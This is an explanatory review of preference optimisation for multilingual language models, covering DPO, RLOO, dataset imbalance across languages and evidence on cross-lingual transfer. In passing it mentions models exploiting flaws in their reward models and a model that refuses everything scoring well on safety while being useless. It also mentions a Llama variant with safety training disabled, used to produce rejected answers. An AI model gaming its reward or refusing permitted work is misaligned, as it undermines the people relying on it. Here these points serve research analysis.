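# Preference optimisation for multilingual language models and the case for language-specific feedback

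## What is preference optimisation, and what changes when a model serves many languages?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt (the user's request) and two answers, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Training on many such pairs makes answers of the chosen kind more likely. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that most research on the technique has dealt with English and Chinese. People use the models in many other languages. One view is that a model needs feedback from speakers of each language it serves. Another is that much of what it learns from English comparisons carries over to other languages, which is called cross-lingual transfer.

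### From raw text to preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Preference optimisation raises this probability for some answers and lowers it for others.

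*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a recent tutorial, describes the two training stages that come before preference optimisation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of documents (more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3). It can then continue almost any text, but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers to prompts, usually from human experts. Preference optimisation is added as a third stage partly because these demonstrations usually cost more to obtain than comparisons between answers, and partly because imitation alone gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

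In the tutorial's example of a preference pair, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer proposes an apology, a reason and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. Zeng and colleagues consider the choice clear on grounds of politeness and professionalism. They may be right, but labellers in Seoul and Amsterdam might disagree about how much deference a student owes a professor.

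InstructGPT set the pattern for chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it at OpenAI from the older model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and comparisons for about 33,000. The last round of training used a further 31,000 prompts. For each comparison prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

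Over 96% of that data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had captured the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not broader "human values". Even within that group, two labellers agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Since people disagree, and sometimes contradict themselves, a method that learns from comparisons has to allow for noise. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the answer with the higher score wins more often than not:

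$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, it wins about 95% of the time.

Only the gap between two answers' scores affects the predicted preference, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to the scores without changing any predicted preference. That amount can differ between languages, because a prompt's language is part of the prompt. Comparisons between Turkish answers therefore show how those answers rank against one another, but not whether a Turkish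 answer with a score of 2 is as good as an English answer with a score of 2. So a lower average score in Turkish doesn't prove that the Turkish answers are worse.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to produce these scores. Developers often start from the fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. Writing y_w for the chosen answer (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), training minimises this loss, averaged over the pairs:

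$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the two answers equally, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.313 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and rises to 1.313 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores to match the labels as closely as possible, regardless of who or what supplied them.

### Using the scores: RLHF and RLOO

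In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the scores. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy taken after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far π has drifted from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For a single answer, the penalty subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the score. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points.

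Rafailov and colleagues explain why the penalty is needed. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and a language model trained only to score highly will drift away from such answers or repeat a few high-scoring ones. In a lower-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or training data regardless of how many people speak it, the reward model may be accurate for only a small range of answers from the start.

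There remains the question of how to change the model's parameters so that the scores rise. The early systems used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which may keep four models in memory at once. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that most of this machinery is unnecessary when training starts from an already competent model, and revived a simpler method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). For each prompt the model writes k answers. The method compares each answer's score with the average of the others and moves the parameters accordingly:

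$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i|x)$$

R is the score after the drift penalty, and the gradient ∇ log π(y_i|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y_i more likely. Suppose two answers score 2 and 1. The first gets a weight of 2 − 1 = +1 and the second a weight of 1 − 2 = −1. The update is the average of the two weighted gradients, or half the first gradient minus half the second, so the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same update. So if a reward model marks every Turkish answer down by the same amount, the error cancels, but if it ranks the Turkish answers wrongly, training passes that error on to the language model.

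### Skipping the reward model: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, whose best possible solution has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, multiplied by e^(r/β), and divided by a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solved for the score, that equation gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. No one can calculate that term in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and in the difference the term disappears. What is left is a loss that needs the two models' probabilities and nothing else:

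$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

The quantity in the large brackets is the margin. When training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. At a margin of 1, the loss is 0.313. These values match the reward model's because the formula is the same, with probabilities in place of scores. To reach a margin of 1 when β = 0.5, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must grow to about 7.4 times its starting value. When β = 0.1, it must grow to about 22,000 times its starting value.

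The margin between the preferred and rejected answers is relative, so it can grow even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The probability they lose then goes to answers that no one has compared.

### Who judges, and when

Standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand. RLOO trains online, scoring answers that the model generates during training. Offline training takes less compute and needs no reward model in memory, but the fixed pairs may cover mistakes the model never makes and omit ones it does make. Online training addresses the model's current mistakes, and Dang and colleagues got better results from it in their experiment with 23 languages. However, it needs judgements on a continuous stream of new answers. People cannot supply them fast enough, so a reward model does, and the language model can learn to exploit any flaw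 in that reward model.

Who judges the answers matters at least as much as which algorithm is used. InstructGPT's preference pairs came from human contractors, but much later work relies on AI feedback, meaning preference labels that a reward model or language model produces instead of a person. In Dang and colleagues' work, a reward model from Cohere ranked the answers in all 23 languages, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo then evaluated the trained models. No Vietnamese speaker helped rank the Vietnamese answers, so the model learned to favour answers that Cohere's reward model scored highly, which may or may not be the ones a Vietnamese speaker would prefer. The line between human and AI feedback is less sharp than the names suggest, since ordinary RLHF also uses a reward model to extend a limited number of human judgements to answers that no human has read.

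Researchers usually measure the result of preference optimisation by win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer is judged better than another's. The judge can be a person or a language model told to pick the better of two answers, known as an AI judge. If the judge can declare ties, a model can have a win rate below 50% and still win more often than it loses. For example, one of Dang and colleagues' models won 43.3% of its comparisons with the starting model, lost 40.6% and tied the rest.

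### What many languages add

None of the formulas has a term for language, so in principle the same code could train on pairs from a hundred languages. However, *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply of human preference data as severely unequal between languages, with high-quality pairs close to non-existent for many of them.

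Where preference pairs do exist, training on different languages updates the same parameters, so an update that helps one language can harm another. There is little evidence of such harm in preference training. Dang and colleagues found that the English win rate under DPO fell from 52.0% to 44.5% when they divided a fixed total of 50,000 prompts among 23 languages instead of using only English prompts, and they attributed the drop to interference between languages. But the same change cut the number of English prompts from 50,000 to roughly 2,200, which might have lowered the English win rate even without interference.

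The obvious way to address the scarcity of preference data is to translate English pairs. Translated text tends to carry traces of the original language in its word order, idiom and choice of words, which linguists call translationese. If both answers in a pair are translations, the model can learn from the label which content is better, but not how to sound like a native writer, because neither answer does. To counter this, Dang and colleagues paired a machine-translated answer with one that a multilingual model had written directly in the language. Their reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the pairs steered the model away from translationese.

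It is hard to tell how much of that 91% was due to wording, because the translated answers also came from a different model, one proficient mainly in English. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made a similar set of pairs in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, but their translated answers had already been marked as preferred in an English dataset. GPT-4 favoured the directly written answer only 56% of the time overall, though closer to 70% in most languages. The bias against translated wording is probably real but a good deal weaker than 91% suggests.

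A cruder failure is to answer in the wrong language. In *TLPO*, Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a Llama model that answered a Korean question in Korean with Ukrainian words mixed in. They tested four small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, using an automatic check of the characters in each word. When English words were allowed, 96.7% of answers passed, but only 63.3% did when any English counted as an error. The strict count is surely too harsh, because people freely use English abbreviations and technical terms in all four languages. The check also cannot catch a Portuguese word in a Spanish answer, because both languages use the same alphabet. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) reports that the fault is more common in lower-resource languages, where users have the fewest alternatives.

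Language switching seems to come more from how a model ranks tokens than from missing vocabulary. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching language. The model ranked a token from the wrong language first 56.74% of the time, but a token from the right language was among its top three 99.29% of the time. Preference training should be good at reordering these candidates, and it does help. In Choo and colleagues' tests, with English words allowed, DPO raised the share of clean answers from 96.7% to 98.3%. It also lowered the average score on general tests of knowledge and reasoning from 58.35% to 55.94%. They attribute this drop to DPO treating each answer as a whole. When a Korean answer is rejected because of one stray word, the sound Korean around that word also loses probability. Their own method, which changes the model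 only at the point where the wrong word appears, reached 99.2% clean answers with almost no loss on the general tests.

### When communities want different things

Apart from these difficulties, people may disagree about what a good answer is. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for this because it assumes one score per answer. Suppose that 80% of one community prefers answer A and 80% of another prefers answer B. If their comparisons are pooled in equal numbers, each answer wins half the time, so the best-fitting reward model gives both answers the same score even though each community has a clear preference. If the first community instead supplies 90% of the comparisons, A wins 74% of the pooled total. The trained model will then lean towards A for everybody, including the second community, where 80% prefer B.

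If the two communities write in different languages, the prompt's language shows which ranking applies, and one reward model can learn both, provided it has enough pairs from each. Lin and colleagues build on this idea. They assume that each language has its own preference distribution, shaped by things like grammar and culture, but they do not set out to test this.

It is also only roughly true, because language, country and culture do not coincide. Mexicans, Argentines and Spaniards share a language but differ in much else, and Switzerland has four national languages. Languages also have dialects, which Dang and colleagues acknowledge they did not distinguish. Aakanksha and colleagues give a clearer example, a prompt in Filipino that asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous people in the Philippines whom the education system has left out. Recognising the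 malice in the question requires knowledge of this group that a fluent Filipino speaker could lack. Collecting language-specific feedback, meaning speakers' judgements about which answers in their language suit them, therefore still requires deciding which speakers to ask.

### Three meanings of "aligned across languages"

A claim that a model is aligned in many languages can mean at least three things. The model may be equally helpful, giving fluent, correct and useful answers in every language. It may be equally safe, so that a request for dangerous help is no more likely to succeed in Hindi than in English. Or its answers may suit a particular community, meaning that they reflect what people there want and avoid harms that outsiders would overlook.

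Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. The main test set that Dang and colleagues used leaves out instructions with culturally specific or geographic references, so a high win rate on it is evidence of helpfulness but hardly any evidence of local fit. Aakanksha and colleagues measured helpfulness by win rate and safety by the percentage of harmful answers. Separate measures are useful because a model that refused every request would have a perfect safety score but be useless. They also separated global harms, which people recognise almost everywhere, from local ones, and asked native speakers to write the prompts for both. A test set translated from English would be very unlikely to include the question about the Badjao.

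## Why has preference training concentrated on English and Chinese?

A question like the one about the Badjao can enter a preference dataset only if someone who knows of the group helps build it. In counts of public preference datasets, English is far ahead and Chinese is a distant second. These counts also cast doubt on the usual explanation that human judgements cost too much to collect in every language.

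### What the public datasets contain

The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 16 preference datasets from before spring 2024. Eleven are in English, three are in Chinese and two cover several languages. The gap is wider when measured by number of items. The English sets hold about 2.2 million, the Chinese sets about 152,000 and the multilingual sets about 52,000. The English figure excludes one set of 10.8 million items from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, which would dominate the total. These totals are rough because an item may be a pair of answers, a scored answer or a single step in a maths solution.

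A dataset called "multilingual" can still be mostly in one or two languages. One of the two multilingual sets comes from OpenAssistant (OASST1), a project in which volunteers wrote conversations and judged the answers. Over 70% of its conversations are in English or Spanish (Devine, 2024, *Are You Sure?*).

Later releases are more varied. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena see answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, draws on about 140,000 of these votes in 126 languages. English accounts for 52% of them, Polish for 10%, Russian for 7% and Chinese for only 5%. The other 122 languages average about 300 votes each.

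Having many speakers is no guarantee of data. Indonesian has over 200 million, but Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *INDOPREF*, say that it had no preference dataset written and judged by native speakers before theirs. In the same year, the groups M-A-P and 2077AI released a Chinese dataset about 250 times as large, which they describe in *COIG-P* (2025). Language models did all the labelling. Some of the better-known sets show how much both the languages and the judges vary:

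| Dataset | Language | Approximate size | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | English | 169,000 | Crdworkers |
| UltraFeedback (Tsinghua University and others) | English | 64,000 | A language model |
| OASST1 pairs | Several, mostly English and Spanish | 19,000 | Volunteers |
| CValues (Alibaba) | Chinese | 145,000 | A reward model |
| COIG-P | Chinese | 1,007,000 | Eight language models |
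| Chatbot Arena votes | 126 languages, 52% English | 140,000 | Visitors to the site |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 13 languages | 40,000 | Human annotators |
| INDOPREF | Indonesian | 4,100 | Native speakers |

### The count of 113 out of 144

Safety researchers often quote a different figure, that 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) are in English only. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) cite it from *SafetyPrompts*, a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) of open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Ten of the 144 are in Chinese only. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each, and the other 16 combine English with at least one other language.

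Most of the datasets in this count are tests. Developers intended 112 of them only for evaluating models, and just six consist of good example conversations made for training. The figure therefore provides little direct evidence about preference pairs, though it shows the same pattern as the counts above.

The search may also have favoured English. Röttger and colleagues began with datasets they knew, asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, and then followed references between papers. They included only datasets available on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data, so they would have missed a Chinese dataset hosted elsewhere. Such a bias is unlikely to account for a gap of 113 to 10.

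*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers, including several that introduce new safety data for Southeast Asian languages and one that does so for Tibetan. It still describes most alignment methods as designed mainly for English, and it finds that African languages are especially short of safety tests.

### Is it the cost of human judgement?

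Researchers often blame the cost of collecting data and training models. Dang and colleagues call human annotation in many languages expensive and slow, and Krasnodębska and colleagues say that aligning each language separately is costly and often impractical, but neither team gives a price. One of the few figures is second-hand. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, repeats an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference labels for its model Llama 2. Meta reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that it had collected over a million human comparisons, which would put the price at a little under $8 each. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons in one more language would cost roughly $80,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for Meta.

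Preference comparisons cost money to collect in English too, so cost alone can't explain why developers chose English. A plausible inference is that a developer with a limited budget starts with the language most of its staff and customers use, and each further language then adds costs for recruiting annotators and checking their work.

There is some evidence that human labour was not the main obstacle. If it were, datasets with AI feedback should cover more languages than datasets with human feedback, but the reverse is true among the 16 sets in *Datasets for Large Language Models*. Of the four that rely on judgements by models, three are in English and one is in Chinese, while both multilingual sets rely on people. Nectar, a later set of about 183,000 items in which GPT-4 ranked the answers, is also entirely in English. The sample is small, but it suggests that removing human annotators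 did not by itself move developers beyond English and Chinese.

AI feedback also costs money. Devine had GPT-4 rank answers in 62 languages and limited the prompts to 100 per language to keep costs down. The finished dataset had 2,714 prompts, less than a tenth of the number used for InstructGPT's comparisons.

Small teams can afford some human ratings if they use them carefully. Wiyono and colleagues obtained 4,099 Indonesian preference pairs from only 522 prompts by having annotators rate five answers to each prompt, which gives up to ten pairs. That is enough to test a reward model, but far fewer pairs than were used to train Llama 2.

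### Who builds the datasets

Röttger and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance in safety data to who publishes it. Of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets, 16 are based in the United States. The others are Bocconi University in Italy, the University of Oxford, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Location matters less than this suggests. Researchers at Bocconi contributed to 11 of the datasets, yet none of the 144 is in Italian only. UltraFeedback, from Tsinghua and its partners, and PKU-SafeRLHF, another large preference dataset from Peking University, are both in English. Researchers probably choose English because it is the field's shared language, so an English dataset gets more users and citations wherever its authors live. Nobody has measured how strongly this influences their choice.

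The location of the people who give feedback has a more visible effect. A project open to everyone collects feedback in the languages its participants use. Chatbot Arena received about twice as many votes in Polish as in Chinese, although Polish has roughly 40 million speakers and Chinese has more than a billion. Presumably most people in China use Chinese chatbots and have little reason to visit an American site for comparing chatbots.

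### Models that can write and judge

A preference pair needs two answers worth comparing, and initially, few open models could write such answers in many languages. Dang and colleagues note that a little over 5% of Llama 3's pretraining data was high-quality non-English text, spread over more than 30 languages. Devine excluded Llama 3 when choosing models to write multilingual answers, on the grounds that it was monolingual.

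Stronger commercial models could fill the gap, but their owners may not allow it. Dang and colleagues generated their answers with Cohere's Command models, whose terms of use forbid training other models on their output. The team needed an exception, even though most of them worked at Cohere or its research arm. An outside team might not have received one.

This obstacle has shrunk, at least for European languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues used open models to generate more than 100,000 harmful prompts in each of 12 languages, including Latvian and Slovenian. After filtering, they kept over 4,000 preference pairs per language. The chosen answer was always a refusal, and the rejected answer came from a version of Llama with its safety training disabled. Automatic safety classifiers checked the labels. English still had a small advantage because Llama produced harmful prompts more readily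 in English than in Polish.

Training data and tests for reward models are also scarce outside English. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on Chinese reward models, describes both as focused mostly on English.

### Tests that reward English

Developers tend to improve what they can measure and publish. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of 29 releases of leading models up to July 2024 came with numerical safety results. The five open datasets used most often in those results were all in English, led by TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer who had made a model safer in Tamil could not have demonstrated the improvement with any of these datasets.

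Even multilingual research relies on English tests. Dang and colleagues chose their reward model partly because it ranked fourth on RewardBench, an English leaderboard, although they also checked its agreement with GPT-4-Turbo in other languages. The dominance of English tests is well documented. It is reasonable to guess that this dominance leads developers to collect English preferences, but it could equally be that people write tests in the languages that models already handle well.

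### Reusing English data

Once a large English dataset exists, the cheapest way to make another is to adapt it. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones. Translation extends this reuse to other languages. The dataset with the most languages in their review covers 106, but its test cases are machine translations from English. The other 143 datasets cover only 31 languages in total. Okapi likewise provides translated preference data in 26 languages.

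Translation is mainly a response to the shortage, but it may also prolong it. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project that translated preference data with a large Llama model and filtered out the poor translations. The remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Such results give developers less reason to pay Hindi speakers for their opinions, even though the questions and judgements in translated data come from elsewhere.

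Prompts can be translated from languages other than English. Krasnodębska and colleagues, two of whom work at a Polish research institute, translated example prompts from Polish into English and ten other languages. Their choice suggests that researchers reuse the material they already have, which for most of them is in English.

### Why Chinese is the exception

Chinese has its own large AI companies, whose developers, annotators and users can all work in the same language. For these companies, feedback in Chinese is feedback on their main product. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes how the developers of the chatbot ChatGLM collected human preferences with a particular focus on Chinese, trained a reward model on them and used it to improve models with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters. These models then went into ChatGLM's online service.

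The wider supply of Chinese text and models also helps. *COIG-P* gathered about 93,000 prompts, many from Chinese question-and-answer sites such as Zhihu. Five of the eight models that scored the answers came from Chinese companies. Two postgraduate students checked 240 of the resulting pairs and approved about 91% of them.

French is a major language with plenty of text online, but *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) found no open instruction data originally written in it. The study planned to build preference pairs from such data and found a limited amount in Chinese, so it ran its experiment in Chinese. A language with a small lead in data can therefore attract the next study, which adds to that lead.

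Chinese preference data is plentiful only by comparison with data in languages other than English. *Cheems* describes the existing Chinese preference sets as small or limited to particular tasks. *COIG-P* lists six earlier sets with about 637,000 items in total, more than half of them in one set whose name suggests a Chinese version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *COIG-P* also reports that training on most of the older sets made a model worse at Chinese tasks, as judged by GPT-4o. This result needs independent confirmation because the paper introduces a competing dataset.

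### What developers disclose

Some preference data is not public. Meta's million comparisons for Llama 2 are missing from the list of 16 public sets, yet they equal almost half of the list's English total without Stack Exchange. Multilingual data can be just as hard to obtain. According to *CAPO* (2025), four earlier multilingual projects never released their preference data, including those of Dang and colleagues and of Aakanksha and colleagues, whose test prompts are public. *CAPO* instead used machine translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as chosen and the original as rejected. This provided human judgements in eight languages besides English, but only about how to translate a sentence.

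Some disclosures from 2025 and 2026 are more informative. HelpSteer3-Preference identifies its labels as human and covers 13 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues give the number of training examples per language (2,889) and name the models that wrote and checked them. They also had a sample of 1,200 pairs audited, and every chosen answer was a valid refusal. From these details, an outsider can see that the 12 languages have equal amounts of data and that their preferences all began with models and a rule that harmful requests should be refused.

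## Does preference training work across many languages at once?

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) described in *Okapi* what they believed were the first open models trained with RLHF in many languages. They trained a separate model for each of 26 languages besides English, from Russian to Kannada. Within about a year, multilingual models without preference training had outperformed these models. Dang and colleagues (2024) thought poor data might be the reason, and they trained a single model on up to 23 languages together. That model improved, even in languages with no preference data. It is less clear how much it needed data in many languages, and the answer differs between DPO and RLOO.

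### Okapi: 26 languages by way of English

Okapi's data began in English. Lai and colleagues took 52,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset and had an OpenAI model write another 106,000. People had written only the 175 examples that started the process. ChatGPT then translated all 158,000 instructions and their answers into each language. The team didn't ask ChatGPT to write new answers in languages like Telugu or Nepali because they expected its errors and biases to be worse outside English.

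Training in each language had three steps. A base model with 7 billion parameters first learned to imitate 52,000 of the translated answers. It then wrote several answers to each of 42,000 prompts, ChatGPT ranked them, and a reward model for that language learned from the rankings. Finally, the language model answered the remaining 64,000 prompts, and proximal policy optimisation adjusted it to raise the reward model's scores for its answers.

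The ranking also went through English, with ChatGPT translating the prompt and four answers before ranking the translations for correctness, coherence and naturalness. A factual error will usually remain after translation, but a clumsy Tamil sentence can become a smooth English one, so ChatGPT could not reliably mark it down. All four answers also came from a model that had learned to imitate translated text, so there may have been no natural-sounding answer to prefer. *CAPO* similarly criticises translated preference data in general for often carrying over quirks and biases from the source language.

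The measured gains from RLHF were small. Lai and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on the same 158,000 instructions, using multiple-choice tests that ChatGPT had also translated. With BLOOM as the base model, RLHF raised the average score from 28.4% to 30.0% on ARC (school science questions) and from 37.7% to 39.5% on HellaSwag (common sense). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the RLHF models scored 26.9%, compared with 27.1% for BLOOM before any of this training and 25% for guessing.

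RLHF raised ARC and HellaSwag scores about half as much in the seven languages with the least web text as in the high-resource ones. In Kannada, the ARC score rose from 24.5% to 24.6%. A second base model, Meta's original LLaMA, gained slightly more from RLHF, but it supported only 14 of the 26 languages. RLHF is mainly meant to improve the text a model writes, but all of these tests only require the model to choose among fixed options. A model could therefore write much better Indonesian after RLHF and get the same score.

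Dang and colleagues suggest that Okapi fell behind because it relied on translated preferences. That probably contributed, but the models that overtook it also had different base models and fine-tuning data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of translation. RLHF had added less than two points to the BLOOM models on ARC and HellaSwag, so a better base model could easily outweigh its effect, however good the preference data. Okapi also left open whether training on feedback in several languages at once improves results in each, because no Okapi model received feedback in more than one language.

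### One model and four mixtures of data

Dang and colleagues started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model. It had already been pretrained and fine-tuned with supervision in 23 languages but had no preference training, so they could attribute any change to the new stage. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Outside English, each preference pair contained a machine-translated answer and one written directly in the language. Cohere's reward model scored the translated answer lower in 91% of pairs.

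From this material they made four training mixtures:

- 50,000 prompts in English only
- 50,000 prompts in five languages, with 10,000 in each
- 50,000 prompts in all 23 languages, with about 2,200 in each
- 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages, with 10,000 in each

The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. Dang and colleagues describe them as covering a range of language families and scripts. The families do vary, but all five use the Latin alphabet, while 10 of the other 18 languages do not.

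They trained one DPO model and one RLOO model on each mixture. DPO learned from the labelled pairs, while RLOO used only the prompts. For each prompt, Aya 23 wrote two new answers during RLOO training, and the same reward model scored them. Pairing translated answers with directly written ones could therefore affect only the DPO models. The best results came from RLOO, which weakens the case that the study succeeded where Okapi's data had failed because its pairs were carefully built.

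For the main test, each trained model answered 200 prompts per language, and GPT-4-Turbo compared its answers with those of the original Aya 23. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions were to favour answers that were in the right language, did what the prompt requested, made sense and were fluent. The instructions included nothing about what speakers of the language might want, and the test prompts avoided cultural and geographic references.

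No person gave a preference. Professional annotators corrected the translated test prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, but did not compare the models' answers. Dang and colleagues chose a judge from a different company than the reward model, to avoid using one model both to supply preferences and to judge the results. They also cite earlier work in which win rates from AI judges tracked those from human judges, but did not repeat that check on their own models.

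### The results across 23 languages

The table gives average results against the original Aya 23. GPT-4-Turbo could declare a tie, so the table also shows the net win rate, which is wins minus losses.

| Training data | RLOO win rate | RLOO net | DPO win rate | DPO net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 46.4% | +7.5 | 43.3% | +2.7 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 54.4% | +18.6 | 43.8% | +4.7 |
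| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 54.0% | +16.0 | 47.0% | +9.9 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 53.4% | +16.4 | 50.2% | +11.2 |

All eight models beat the original model on average, including those trained only on English. Dang and colleagues conclude that adding languages consistently improves results over English alone. Every result supports this, but the pattern of gains differed between the two training methods, RLOO and DPO. RLOO improved by 8 points when training expanded from one language to five, and did not improve further with 23. DPO improved by half a point with five languages, and made larger gains from expanding to 23 languages and then from using more data.

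Some of these differences are too small to mean much. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a result for one language could be 7 points off in either direction. An average over 23 languages is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if the errors in each language were independent. They probably are not, because every language used translations of the same 200 prompts, and a prompt that suits one model in Czech may well suit it in Polish. The true standard error is therefore between 0.7 and 3.5 points. This makes RLOO's three multilingual results (54.4%, 54.0% and 53.4%) a tie, while its 8-point gain over English-only training is probably more than noise in the test.

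Training also adds noise that the test cannot reveal. Some runs took five days, and Dang and colleagues report only one result for each combination of method and data. The English-only RLOO model looks suspiciously weak, since even in English it won only 47.5% of its comparisons, against 55.5% for the five-language model, which had a fifth as many English prompts. Training on other languages may help English that much, but an unlucky run or badly chosen settings would also explain the gap, and would exaggerate the benefit of moving from one language to five. Repeating the English-only run a few times would help to show which explanation is right.

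For languages other than English, Dang and colleagues published individual results only for the models trained on 230,000 prompts. The RLOO model had a positive net win rate in all 23 languages, ranging from +7 in French to +36 in Hindi. The gain was more than twice its standard error in 13 languages, but could plausibly be zero in the other 10, including Arabic, Chinese, Indonesian and Russian. The DPO model beat the original model in 22 languages but lost to it in Spanish, where it won 39.5% of comparisons and lost 50%.

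### Languages with no preference data of their own

The most direct evidence of cross-lingual transfer comes from languages that had no prompts in the preference data. After English-only training, RLOO won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. DPO barely improved, winning 42.9% and losing 40.9%. After training on five languages, RLOO won 54.9% in the remaining 18 languages and DPO won 43.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, though the study's list of main findings gives the gap as 8.3.

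A more telling comparison looks at the same 18 languages with and without data of their own. They had no prompts in the five-language mixture and 10,000 each in the largest one. Averaging the published results for these languages gives:

| Method | Win rate with no prompts in these languages | Win rate with 10,000 prompts in each |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 54.9% | 53.0% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 49.7% |

With RLOO, including prompts in a language made no measurable difference to performance in that language. Greek, Korean and 16 other languages did as well on average when the model was trained only on five languages written in the Latin alphabet as when training included them. The amount of training was similar, since the five-language model went through its 50,000 prompts twice and the largest run gave its best results about halfway through its 230,000. With DPO, these 18 languages scored more than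 6 points higher when training included them. However, the larger mixture also had more than four times as many prompts in total, so the gain did not necessarily come from having preference pairs in each language.

The difference plausibly arises because RLOO corrects the model's own answers. If a model tends to ramble or to miss part of a question, it probably does so in every language, and a correction in German might also fix the habit in Dutch. DPO learns from answers that other models wrote, and outside English the preference labels mostly separated machine-translated wording from text written directly in the language. Learning to avoid awkward wording in Turkish may help a model little in Japanese. This is an inference, because Dang and colleagues did not examine what the models had learned.

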